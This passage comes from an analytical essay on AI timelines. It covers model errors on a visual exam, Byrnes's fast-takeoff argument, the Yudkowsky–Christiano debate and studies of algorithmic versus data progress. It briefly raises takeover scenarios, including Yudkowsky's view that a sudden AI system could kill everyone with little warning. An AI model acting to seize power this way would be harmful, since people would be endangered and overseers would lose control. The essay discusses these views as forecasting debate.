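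The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but on average they got all sixteen answers right in only 86% of the groups. Since they answered at least one question correctly in every group, Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, and that their errors mostly come from using it inconsistently.

That seems too generous to the strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try, and allowing four tries raised the share it could answer only to 97.9%, so it failed about 2% of the questions every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs. Fifteen of the 18 models failed one spatial question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while its three sister questions produced 11 wrong answers in total. In 8% of wrong answers, the model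 missed a changed detail and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Failures like these fit Sutskever's complaint better than they fit carelessness.

The results also give LeCun some support. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning, one of the main sources of recent progress, did little to reduce them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, the share of mathematical and rule-following groups it got entirely right rose from 55% to 98%, but the share of visual groups rose only from 67% to 70%.

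However, newer models did much better at seeing. The table pairs earlier and later models from three companies, all released between late July and late November 2026.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right, all groups | All 16 right, visual groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
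| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |

Claude's visual score doubled within four months. It is unclear from the scores how much of that gain came from a new method rather than more training of the same kind, but a weakness that shrinks this fast is poor evidence that the models will stall. Gemini's small gain is closer to what LeCun would expect.

The comparison with people also needs care. The team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on the models' weak spots. (*HumanSightBench* (November 2026), another visual test, also uses a filter to keep it hard for the models.) People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the team had dropped any that fewer than three of four people solved. If their errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get sixteen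 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Nobody gave people the sixteen-answer test, so the exam can't show that they are more reliable than the best models. It does show that people and models struggle with different kinds of questions, since people did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and verbal ones, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision.

The exam does not test the central claim, because every question stands alone and a model has no chance to learn from the one before. A better test would put an AI agent into an unfamiliar job for six months, without retraining, and measure whether it improved about as much as a new employee does, using only its notes and its context. If it did, that would be strong evidence against Tworek and Sutton's view.

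The mathematical discoveries of 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, are strong evidence against the stronger claim that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. They are weaker evidence against the five researchers' main arguments, because a computer can check a proof, so a model can make many attempts and keep the one that works, without having to remember anything afterwards. LeCun accepts that language models are good at mathematics, but he said so in Seoul after AI had already had considerable success in the field, so his theory accommodates those results more than it predicted them. If proponents of this view keep conceding more abilities to language models, their claim that something basic is missing will become hard to test.

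### How long a missing idea would delay transformative AI

If language models can't reach AGI without new ideas, when it arrives depends on how long people take to find them, and those who think new ideas are needed disagree about that. Tworek said in January 2026 that AGI will need continual learning as its main approach, and he also thought it could arrive by 2029, according to The Decoder. That is earlier than many people who think scaling is enough expect it. Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was perhaps 5 to 20 years away. Karpathy, who sees several gaps in what current models can do, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was about a decade away.

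Suppose someone is certain that one idea is missing. If they think researchers have a 20% chance of finding it in any year, they should put the chance of finding it within five years at 67%. At 5% a year, the chance is 23%. The argument about catastrophic forgetting and visual errors doesn't help to choose between these rates. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for decades without finding a simple and reliable cure, which favours the lower rate. But far more people and computers are now available to work on it, and The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* lists Tworek's company among a growing number of new laboratories looking for fundamentally new approaches.

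Making a new idea work at scale also takes time. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared more than five years later. Progress on reasoning models was much faster. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad ten months later. A new learning method that worked with existing models and data centres could spread about as quickly, but one that needed different chips or years of robot data would probably take longer.

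Transformative AI may also not need the missing ability, because all five researchers are describing what a mind like ours would require. An AI that was good only at science might be transformative even if it learned nothing from one month to the next and couldn't drive a car. Core Automation, which was founded on the premise that today's models are limited, plans to start by automating its research, so it expects AI agents to help find what replaces those models.

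## The view that one discovery could bring advanced AI suddenly

If language models stall, a forecast also depends on how quickly the missing idea leads to advanced AI once someone finds it. More than five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, which gave people time to see where the technology was heading. A minority of researchers expect almost no such warning next time. They think an obscure method could go from looking irrelevant to outperforming people at nearly everything within two years, and perhaps within weeks.

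The main recent argument for this view is Steven Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for AI rapidly becoming superintelligent, which Byrnes takes to mean figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, thinks language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Byrnes assumes this in the essay, so it is best read as an account of what would follow if LeCun, Sutton and the others are right.

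### The brain as evidence for a simpler method

The human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns almost everything it later knows. He argues that the algorithm has to be fairly simple because the instructions for the whole brain fit into about 25,000 genes, which also hold the instructions for the rest of the body. Evolution also had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used the same design, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets.

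Nobody knows how the cortex learns. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories, which have produced only toy simulations. Byrnes points out that anyone with a correct and complete theory could write a program that does what the cortex does. He therefore sees the brain as proof that a powerful, undiscovered learning method exists.

Byrnes also expects such a method to need very little adapting. A person given the controls of an unfamiliar robot gets much better within a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. A company that wanted a language model to manage a restaurant might collect thousands of restaurant emails or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, but he thinks the new kind of AI would learn the job without that preparation.

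The brain shows that such a method is possible. It is weaker evidence that the method is a single idea, since 25,000 genes could easily encode twenty separate tricks. Some of Byrnes's readers also suspect that language models already do roughly what the cortex does, and that the missing part lies in other regions of the brain. If so, developers could add that part to existing models, and the advance would resemble the arrival of reasoning models more than a new start.

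### Why existing chips might be more than enough

Learning methods differ in how much compute they need for the same result, as the comparison of LSTMs with transformers showed. Byrnes guesses that the new method could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish such a training run in 23 days at full speed. He thinks even one gaming graphics card might be enough, though training could then take many months.

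The essay doesn't defend these numbers, but its argument can hold with much less extreme ones. One reader estimated that a human brain does very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation in a lifetime, an amount that cost about $200,000 to rent in 2025. That is fifteen times Byrnes's figure but still under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

Memory could be a bigger problem. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and if each needs one byte, they take up 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming graphics card holds. Storing that would take about 1,250 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That is too many for someone working at home, but many companies already have far more.

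People often call this situation a hardware overhang, meaning a surplus of chips that a better method could use immediately. Byrnes expects the chips to arrive before the idea, whereas in the earlier example of the twelve approaches, the right idea could arrive first and have to wait for the computers it needed. Companies are filling data centres with chips for language models, and whoever finds the better method will be able to use them. The surplus and the eventual jump grow with each year that nobody finds it. However, the new method might run badly on chips designed for transformers, as capsule networks did, which would make much of the surplus useless.

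### Why there would be little warning

Byrnes estimates that once the new method is doing anything impressive, developing it into superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research (30 would be ten people working for three years). He reads *AI 2027* as estimating millions of person-years for the same step.

He reasons that language models begin by imitating people, which makes them useful early but makes progress harder once they have absorbed what people know. The new method would have to work everything out for itself, like AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Such a system needs most of its development to reach the level of a skilled person, and little more to go well beyond it. For most of its development, it would therefore be worse than a language model at everything people pay for, and hardly anyone would have a reason to notice it.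 If he is right, better language models make the warning shorter, because the new method has to do more before it stands out.

After that, several improvements would be easy. Developers could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster, or copy it and combine what the copies learn. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written about the details of the brain. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, and the whole change from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence to take at most two years. He doesn't rule out a single training run going from one to the other within a week. None of this requires AI to improve itself, though he thinks that could make the change even faster.

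In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away, adding that nobody knows. The range is wide because almost all the uncertainty is about the date of the discovery, and there is no trend leading up to it to extrapolate. If the chance of finding the idea is 5% every year, the chance that someone has found it reaches about 10% after two years but about 90% only after 45. If ten years pass without a discovery, the forecast for the next ten is the same as it was at the start. Someone who holds this view may learn very little about timing until the discovery is made, whereas a trend forecaster learns something from every new model.

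### Yudkowsky's case against smooth progress

In 2021 Yudkowsky defended a similar conclusion against Christiano, who expects a slightly worse but already valuable AI to come before any extremely powerful one. Christiano counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep weaker AI from having much economic effect, and that the decisive system would be a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a wider disagreement, in which people who expect a rapid takeoff think AI's abilities could grow much faster than its effect on the economy.

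Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that its effect would be only slightly smaller. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology and nowhere near 10% of our impact on the world. He also said that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and had a tenth of its transactions.

He also compared AI that improves AI to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. The two piles are almost identical, and an almost critical pile existed an hour before the first critical one. This shows that a small change in design can have an enormous effect, but not whether AI research has a similar threshold.

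Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas companies do select AI for that, so AI's usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answered that a few genetic changes to an ape still produced a far more general mind, so changes of that kind must exist, and researchers could come across one.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what the changes were (Christiano and colleagues). Christiano thought the main difference between chimpanzees and humans was brain size, or more of whatever had already been growing in primates. Yudkowsky thought it was better algorithms, which made a larger brain worth its drawbacks. Otherwise, he asked, why hadn't elephants become as intelligent as humans, when their brains are three to four times as heavy? Ajeya Cotra, the third participant, answered that elephants have fewer connections between neurons. If Christiano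 is right about brain size, the human brain is partly evidence for scaling, which matters for Byrnes too.

Earlier in the same conversation, Cotra had suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less than they seemed to. Yudkowsky thought the step from below human level to superintelligence might take anything from two hours to two years. Christiano had no objection to two years. He guessed that the time an AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence would halve each year. At that rate, an AI that needed two hours would come thirteen years after one that needed two years, so there would be no sudden jump. Yudkowsky suspected that the time would instead drop suddenly at some point. When Christiano pressed him for something he expected to see before the drop, Yudkowsky had little to offer, which makes his view hard to test in advance.

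### How often technologies have jumped

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last expanded in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for past cases in which a technology leapt ahead of its trend. It measures each jump by how many years early the advance came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years.

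*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, and another five put one 10 to 100 years ahead. A further 48 looked like jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear to be sure. Only about a third of the trends had a clear jump of a century or more, even though they were chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Because of this selection, the counts give only a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

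Nuclear weapons are the case people most often compare with AI. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, doubling about every 500 years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. That increase, from 2 to 4,500, is 11.1 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates about 7,000 years. If the old trend were linear instead, the same increase would represent three million years of progress, so the estimated size of a jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. For the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, the estimate falls from around 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13 if the growth in ship sizes was already accelerating.

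People could have predicted some of the jumps by following a related trend. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when the record speed for the crossing roughly quadrupled. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles, which cut the time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A rocket that can travel that far has to be extremely fast, so someone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

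High-temperature superconductors fit Byrnes's view better. Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance, and the theory of the time seemed to rule them out at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected type of material that worked at about that limit. The following year, a related material worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, 140 years ahead of the trend.

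Past progress in AI has been smoother than its reputation suggests. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, the network that made neural networks popular for image recognition in 2012, wasn't a jump of that size either, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. In Go, Christiano eventually estimated that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of schedule.

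The forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, to avoid picking cases because they had jumps in progress. Sempere judged, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, that 19 had a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 (24%) seemed to have a big jump. Sempere assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and estimated that about 10% of technologies have a clear jump of a century or more of progress, and that the chance of one in those technologies is about 1% a year.

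### What the base rates say about AI

For a technology picked at random, Sempere's figures imply about a 1% chance of such a jump in any given decade. For AI, Sempere raised them to a 30% chance that the field has a jump at all and a 2% chance each year if it does, which comes to about 5% a decade. Sempere admitted that this adjustment had no principled basis.

A critic thought even this estimate was too high, because the jump would have to come at about the point where AI reaches human level, not just at some point in the history of AI. People have already worked on AI for decades, so they have probably found many of the easy large gains.

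But the measure also misses changes that most people would call sudden. AI has been improving so fast that very few advances would be ten years ahead of the trend. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or about a billionfold increase. Suppose a new method took AI overnight from tasks that take a person 12 hours to tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That might be enough to transform the economy, but AI Impacts wouldn't count it because it would be only about two and a half years ahead of the trend.

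The base rates are therefore a good reason to doubt any particular account of a large leap, including Byrnes's. They are much weaker evidence about whether a smaller leap could bring transformative AI a few years early.

### Would an early version give it away?

The most detailed reply to Byrnes came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. First versions of a new method usually work badly, and Greenblatt expects developers to make up for this with more chips. He argues that a cruder system trained on a large cluster will be able to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the unfinished method with language models or train it on human writing, which would make the change more gradual.

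The first transatlantic telegraph, completed in 1858, shows that a first version can break a record and still work poorly. By AI Impacts' measure, it was more than 2,000 years ahead of the previous trend for short messages. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later.

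Byrnes accepts that early versions will be poor, so poor in his view that nobody outside the field will care, because language models will already do everything those versions can do and more. He thinks adding imitation wouldn't help, because a system that copies what it hears is less likely to stop and ask what that means. On adding parts of the new method to language models, he thinks developers already know and use most of the brain's other tricks and lack only the cortex's algorithm.

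Another reader objected that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so an incomplete version of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. That is a good argument that some incomplete versions would work, but a less convincing one that people will find the parts in an order that produces them. Someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the end, even though the engine's inventors had a working machine at every stage.

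Much of this disagreement depends on how inefficient the first useful version is. Greenblatt suggests it might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime. That would be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifteen times what GPT-4 used, so only a well-funded laboratory could train it and many people would know about the project. If it needs only ten times a human lifetime, a small company could train it quietly. Greenblatt also estimates that going from a skilled Go player's level to far beyond the best human took something like 30 to 300 times more compute. A laboratory already using its largest cluster would need years to get that much more, but one that started on ten chips could rent it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that the history of language models is weak evidence for his expectation that researchers will quickly make a new method efficient.

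The other main reply is that a promising idea attracts money and rivals long before it is complete. Byrnes answers that valuable ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years, as wheels on suitcases did, and that investors can't fund something they don't yet recognise. Recent evidence is mostly against him, since investors have already funded Sutskever, LeCun and Tworek to work on unproven successors to language models. That makes a discovery by an unknown group less likely. But a company that publishes nothing could still make the discovery and keep it secret, so the public might get no warning.

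Byrnes also expected language models only to assist the search for a better learning method, much as search engines do. The mathematical discoveries that AI made in 2026 count against this. If AI systems can make those, they may also be able to find a better learning method, and the companies best placed to use them for this already own the largest clusters. Byrnes says he isn't sure it matters who makes the discovery, because the jump would follow either way, but it does affect his range of 5 to 25 years, which he based partly on how quickly the field was moving in 2025.

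## Whether progress comes from a few large ideas or many small ones

Trend forecasters assume that ideas arrive regularly, while Byrnes and Yudkowsky think a single idea could change everything. Language models have improved quickly enough and for long enough to test these assumptions, and researchers have explained that improvement in two different ways. In one account, a long series of improvements made training steadily cheaper. In the other, most of the gain came from two ideas, and that gain looked steady only because both ideas help more in larger training runs.

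### Measuring what an idea is worth

The compute-equivalent gain can differ between small and large training runs, as it did for the LSTM and the transformer, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function, f(C), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A model trained with the new method on C/f(C) operations performs as well as one trained with the old method on C operations. If the old method needs 10²⁰ operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 10¹⁹, then f(10²⁰) is 10.

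If f is the same for every C, a small experiment is enough to measure it, and the idea helps as much in a huge training run as in a tiny one. If f grows with C, the idea is a scale-dependent innovation, which might save almost nothing in a small experiment and 99% of the compute in a large run. Sometimes f is undefined, because the old method stops improving before it reaches the required level. Karpathy's web agent, which clicked at random and almost never earned a reward, came close to this.

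### Steady progress

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected about 230 sufficiently detailed published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which better methods make parameters and data more effective by a constant percentage each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

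That trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Later papers often give this figure for 2012–2023, the period the data cover. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same nine years, so larger training runs contributed more than better methods did.

To estimate the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues assumed that it lowered error by the same percentage in every model that used it. They estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress, with everything else accounting for the other seven.

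The method assumes a constant rate of improvement, though, so it could hardly have shown progress coming in jumps. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, they found a pronounced difference between the periods before and after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Placing the change at other dates made little difference, and they didn't regard the result as strong evidence of a speed-up. They also called the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, since their data showed no gain of even 10,000-fold, and warned that recent innovations might do little for small models.

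### Two large ideas

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from a change to a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave a factor of 1.67, and a better way of representing word order gave 1.44. Most other changes gave much less.

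The gains were also smaller in combination. If the separate gains from four of these changes multiplied, the total would have been 3.55 times, but it was only 1.33 times. With the move from the LSTM to the transformer included, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7 times, and the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run far worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates how much better modern engines are. Multiplying published gains together will probably overestimate progress for the same reason.

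They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. As training compute C increased, the part of the loss that training can remove fell as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the transformer. For a transformer with the four older components, it fell as C^−0.089, almost the same as for the modern one. The later refinements therefore helped by a roughly constant factor, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers made every further increase in compute more useful.

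A small difference between exponents has a large effect over many orders of magnitude. If the two methods reach the same loss, f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so the transformer's lead nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. When Gundlach and colleagues tightened the target for the removable loss from 3.4 to 2.5, the lead grew from 7.9 to 29 times. By the fitted formula, the LSTM needs about a hundred times more compute to meet the tighter target, so two near-doublings are what one would expect. (The figures of 6.3 and 26 given earlier come from a previous version of the same work.)

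The second idea corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with a hundred times more compute should train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about tenfold, a correction that became known as Chinchilla, after their model. Kaplan's team made the mistake partly because it ran small experiments and didn't count some of the parameters.

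By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction is worth a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP but about 7 at 10²³. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Some of the field's measured progress may therefore have been recovery from its own error. That part of the estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how many developers followed the mistaken advice.

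The table shows Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a size typical of notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares are calculated from their logarithms.

| Source of gain | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Changes worth the same at every scale | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
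| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent ideas make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale ((2.55 + 0.57) / 3.53). The total is equivalent to a factor of about 3,400, which is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data or tokenizers (which divide text into tokens), or many small unmeasured improvements, might explain the difference.

If this account is right, a smooth trend doesn't show that new ideas arrive steadily. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only a few parts of the network for each token. These models appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but they stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who uses the first comparison could mistake the growing benefit of one idea from 2017, the transformer, for a series of new ideas.

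### How much weight the reconstruction can bear

The largest LSTM experiments used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the same two ideas accounted for most of the gain in every version they tried. The finding that a few ideas dominate is therefore much better supported than the figure of 3,360.

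The comparison may still understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at scale and far less time doing this for LSTMs, and better settings could narrow the gap. If so, some of the transformer's apparent superiority comes from the extra work researchers have put into training it.

In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, called the new study's extrapolation heroic and pointed out that an idea's dependence on scale might itself change with scale. But he gave the result considerable weight because it helps explain how GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 could differ so much in efficiency when their designs are not very different. The models appeared almost six years apart, and at his best guess of tenfold progress a year, the later one would be about a million times more efficient.

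Other evidence favours scale-dependence. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes experiments with a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in which three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Published estimates for ideas that need large computers, mainly the transformer, were 10 to 50 times or more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that mixture-of-experts models, which Gundlach and colleagues credited with a constant twofold gain, probably also gain more at larger scales. Moving that twofold gain into the scale-dependent group would raise that group's share from 88% to about 97%. However, the two studies Forethought relies on disagree about the size of the mixture-of-experts gain, with one estimating 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at only 10²⁰.

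The 22,000-fold figure may also be statistically biased. Companies usually test a method on a small scale before deciding how much compute and data to give it, but Ho and colleagues treated all laboratories in a given year as equally good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can distort the estimate in either direction. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the estimate is too low because it attributes some of the progress from methods to data. If better methods let them use less data, the estimate is too high. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in one version of the first case and 93% in one version of the second.

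Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. They calculated it by dividing by the exponent that describes how loss falls with the amount of data. Their fit gave an exponent of about 0.04, but controlled experiments give about 0.37, so their rate could be about nine times too high. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The full correction seems too strong, though. At a ninth of the rate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold over nine years, less than the 7.9-fold gain Gundlach and colleagues measured directly in very small models. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure only a first pass, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Still, the correction means that coming close to 22,000 is little reason to trust the reconstruction. Later work has not settled the matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*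 (2025), which measures progress by test scores instead of loss, also assumes in its main estimate that gains are equal at every scale.

### The case that better data did most of the work

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks both accounts overstate the role of algorithms. Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* compares Llama 2, Meta's model from 2023, with Alibaba's later Qwen3. The two have almost identical architectures and training methods, but Qwen3 is far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions much like those in the tests used to evaluate models.

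Companies behave as if data matters. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data to the large laboratories, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year. As a test, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the trained models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At the largest compute budget, six years of better data improved results as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of better model designs improved them as much as multiplying it by 3.7.

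Multiplying these gives 44, but Patel and Han put the combined improvement at a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their separate effects predicts the test scores well. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap about as much as those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

The experiment is good evidence that data improvements have been large. It can't show that they mattered more than the transformer, which dominates the other account, because the oldest model design it tested, GPT-2, is already a transformer. The largest run also used only about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text as well as good. They also think model research made very large training runs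 possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit their measure doesn't capture.

The studies also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text and measured its loss on that kind of text, so better data couldn't help. Patel and Han tested whether models answered questions correctly, where suitable data helps a lot. One of Gundlach's co-authors, replying to a discussion of Millidge's essay, said their work wasn't meant to explain improvements in capability more broadly. Answering questions is closer to the ability that matters for forecasting when AI can do people's jobs, though still far from it.

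Byrnes tries to fit all of this together. He thinks the transformer and the Chinchilla correction were important, and that other improvements to the learning algorithm have probably added less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He lists three other kinds of progress that affect performance or cost:

- methods that let models handle much longer texts, whose value he can't quantify
- engineering that makes better use of particular chips, which can save a lot but has a ceiling, since a chip can't be more than 100% busy
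- better data, including data that larger models generate for smaller ones

He puts changes such as reasoning and learning from human feedback in a fifth group, because they alter what a model can do in ways that "efficiency" doesn't capture well. He also suspects that Amodei counted some hardware improvements twice in his estimate of fourfold progress a year.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that hardware became 6 times cheaper, learning algorithms 5 times better, engineering 2.5 times better and data 8 times better, which multiplies to 600. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

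Data improves mostly through many small changes, such as better filters and thousands of examples written by experts. So there is a good case that progress comes from many small improvements, but more of them seem to be in the data than in the algorithms.

### Reasoning models

The training method behind the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 is the most recent candidate for a large idea. A developer has a trained language model write out its reasoning on problems whose answers a computer can check, then reinforces the attempts that succeed. The model learns to try different approaches and correct its mistakes.

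Anson Ho and Arden Berg's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 without reasoning training. The estimate uses a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models. On a test of advanced science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute, although the reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the cost. Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, centred on about 10.

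A tenfold gain equals about two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, or one year at Ho's newer guess of tenfold a year. That is a large advance, but not far outside what a trend forecaster might expect to see occasionally.

Some of the gain comes from using more compute to answer each question. For one of Anthropic's models, Ho and Berg attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to longer thinking, which made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated that the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A reader objected that later models in the data were more likely to have had reasoning training. Scher replied that a better training method is what algorithmic progress means,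 but accepted that the comparison might be unfair if a model saves training compute by using more compute to answer each question.

The larger effect was on the speed of later progress. The doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from about seven months to about 3.5 months, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures, including METR's, with eight possible trend curves. Three of the four had accelerated, and the best description was a separate straight line for reasoning models, with a sudden jump and then progress two to three times as fast.

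A change in the rate of progress affects a forecast more than a single jump does. For AI to go from tasks that take a person 12 hours to tasks that take a working year, its time horizon must double about 7.4 times. That would take 52 months at the old rate of one doubling about every 7 months, and 26 months at the new rate of one about every 3.5 months. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave faster growth in time horizons as a reason for moving their forecasts earlier.

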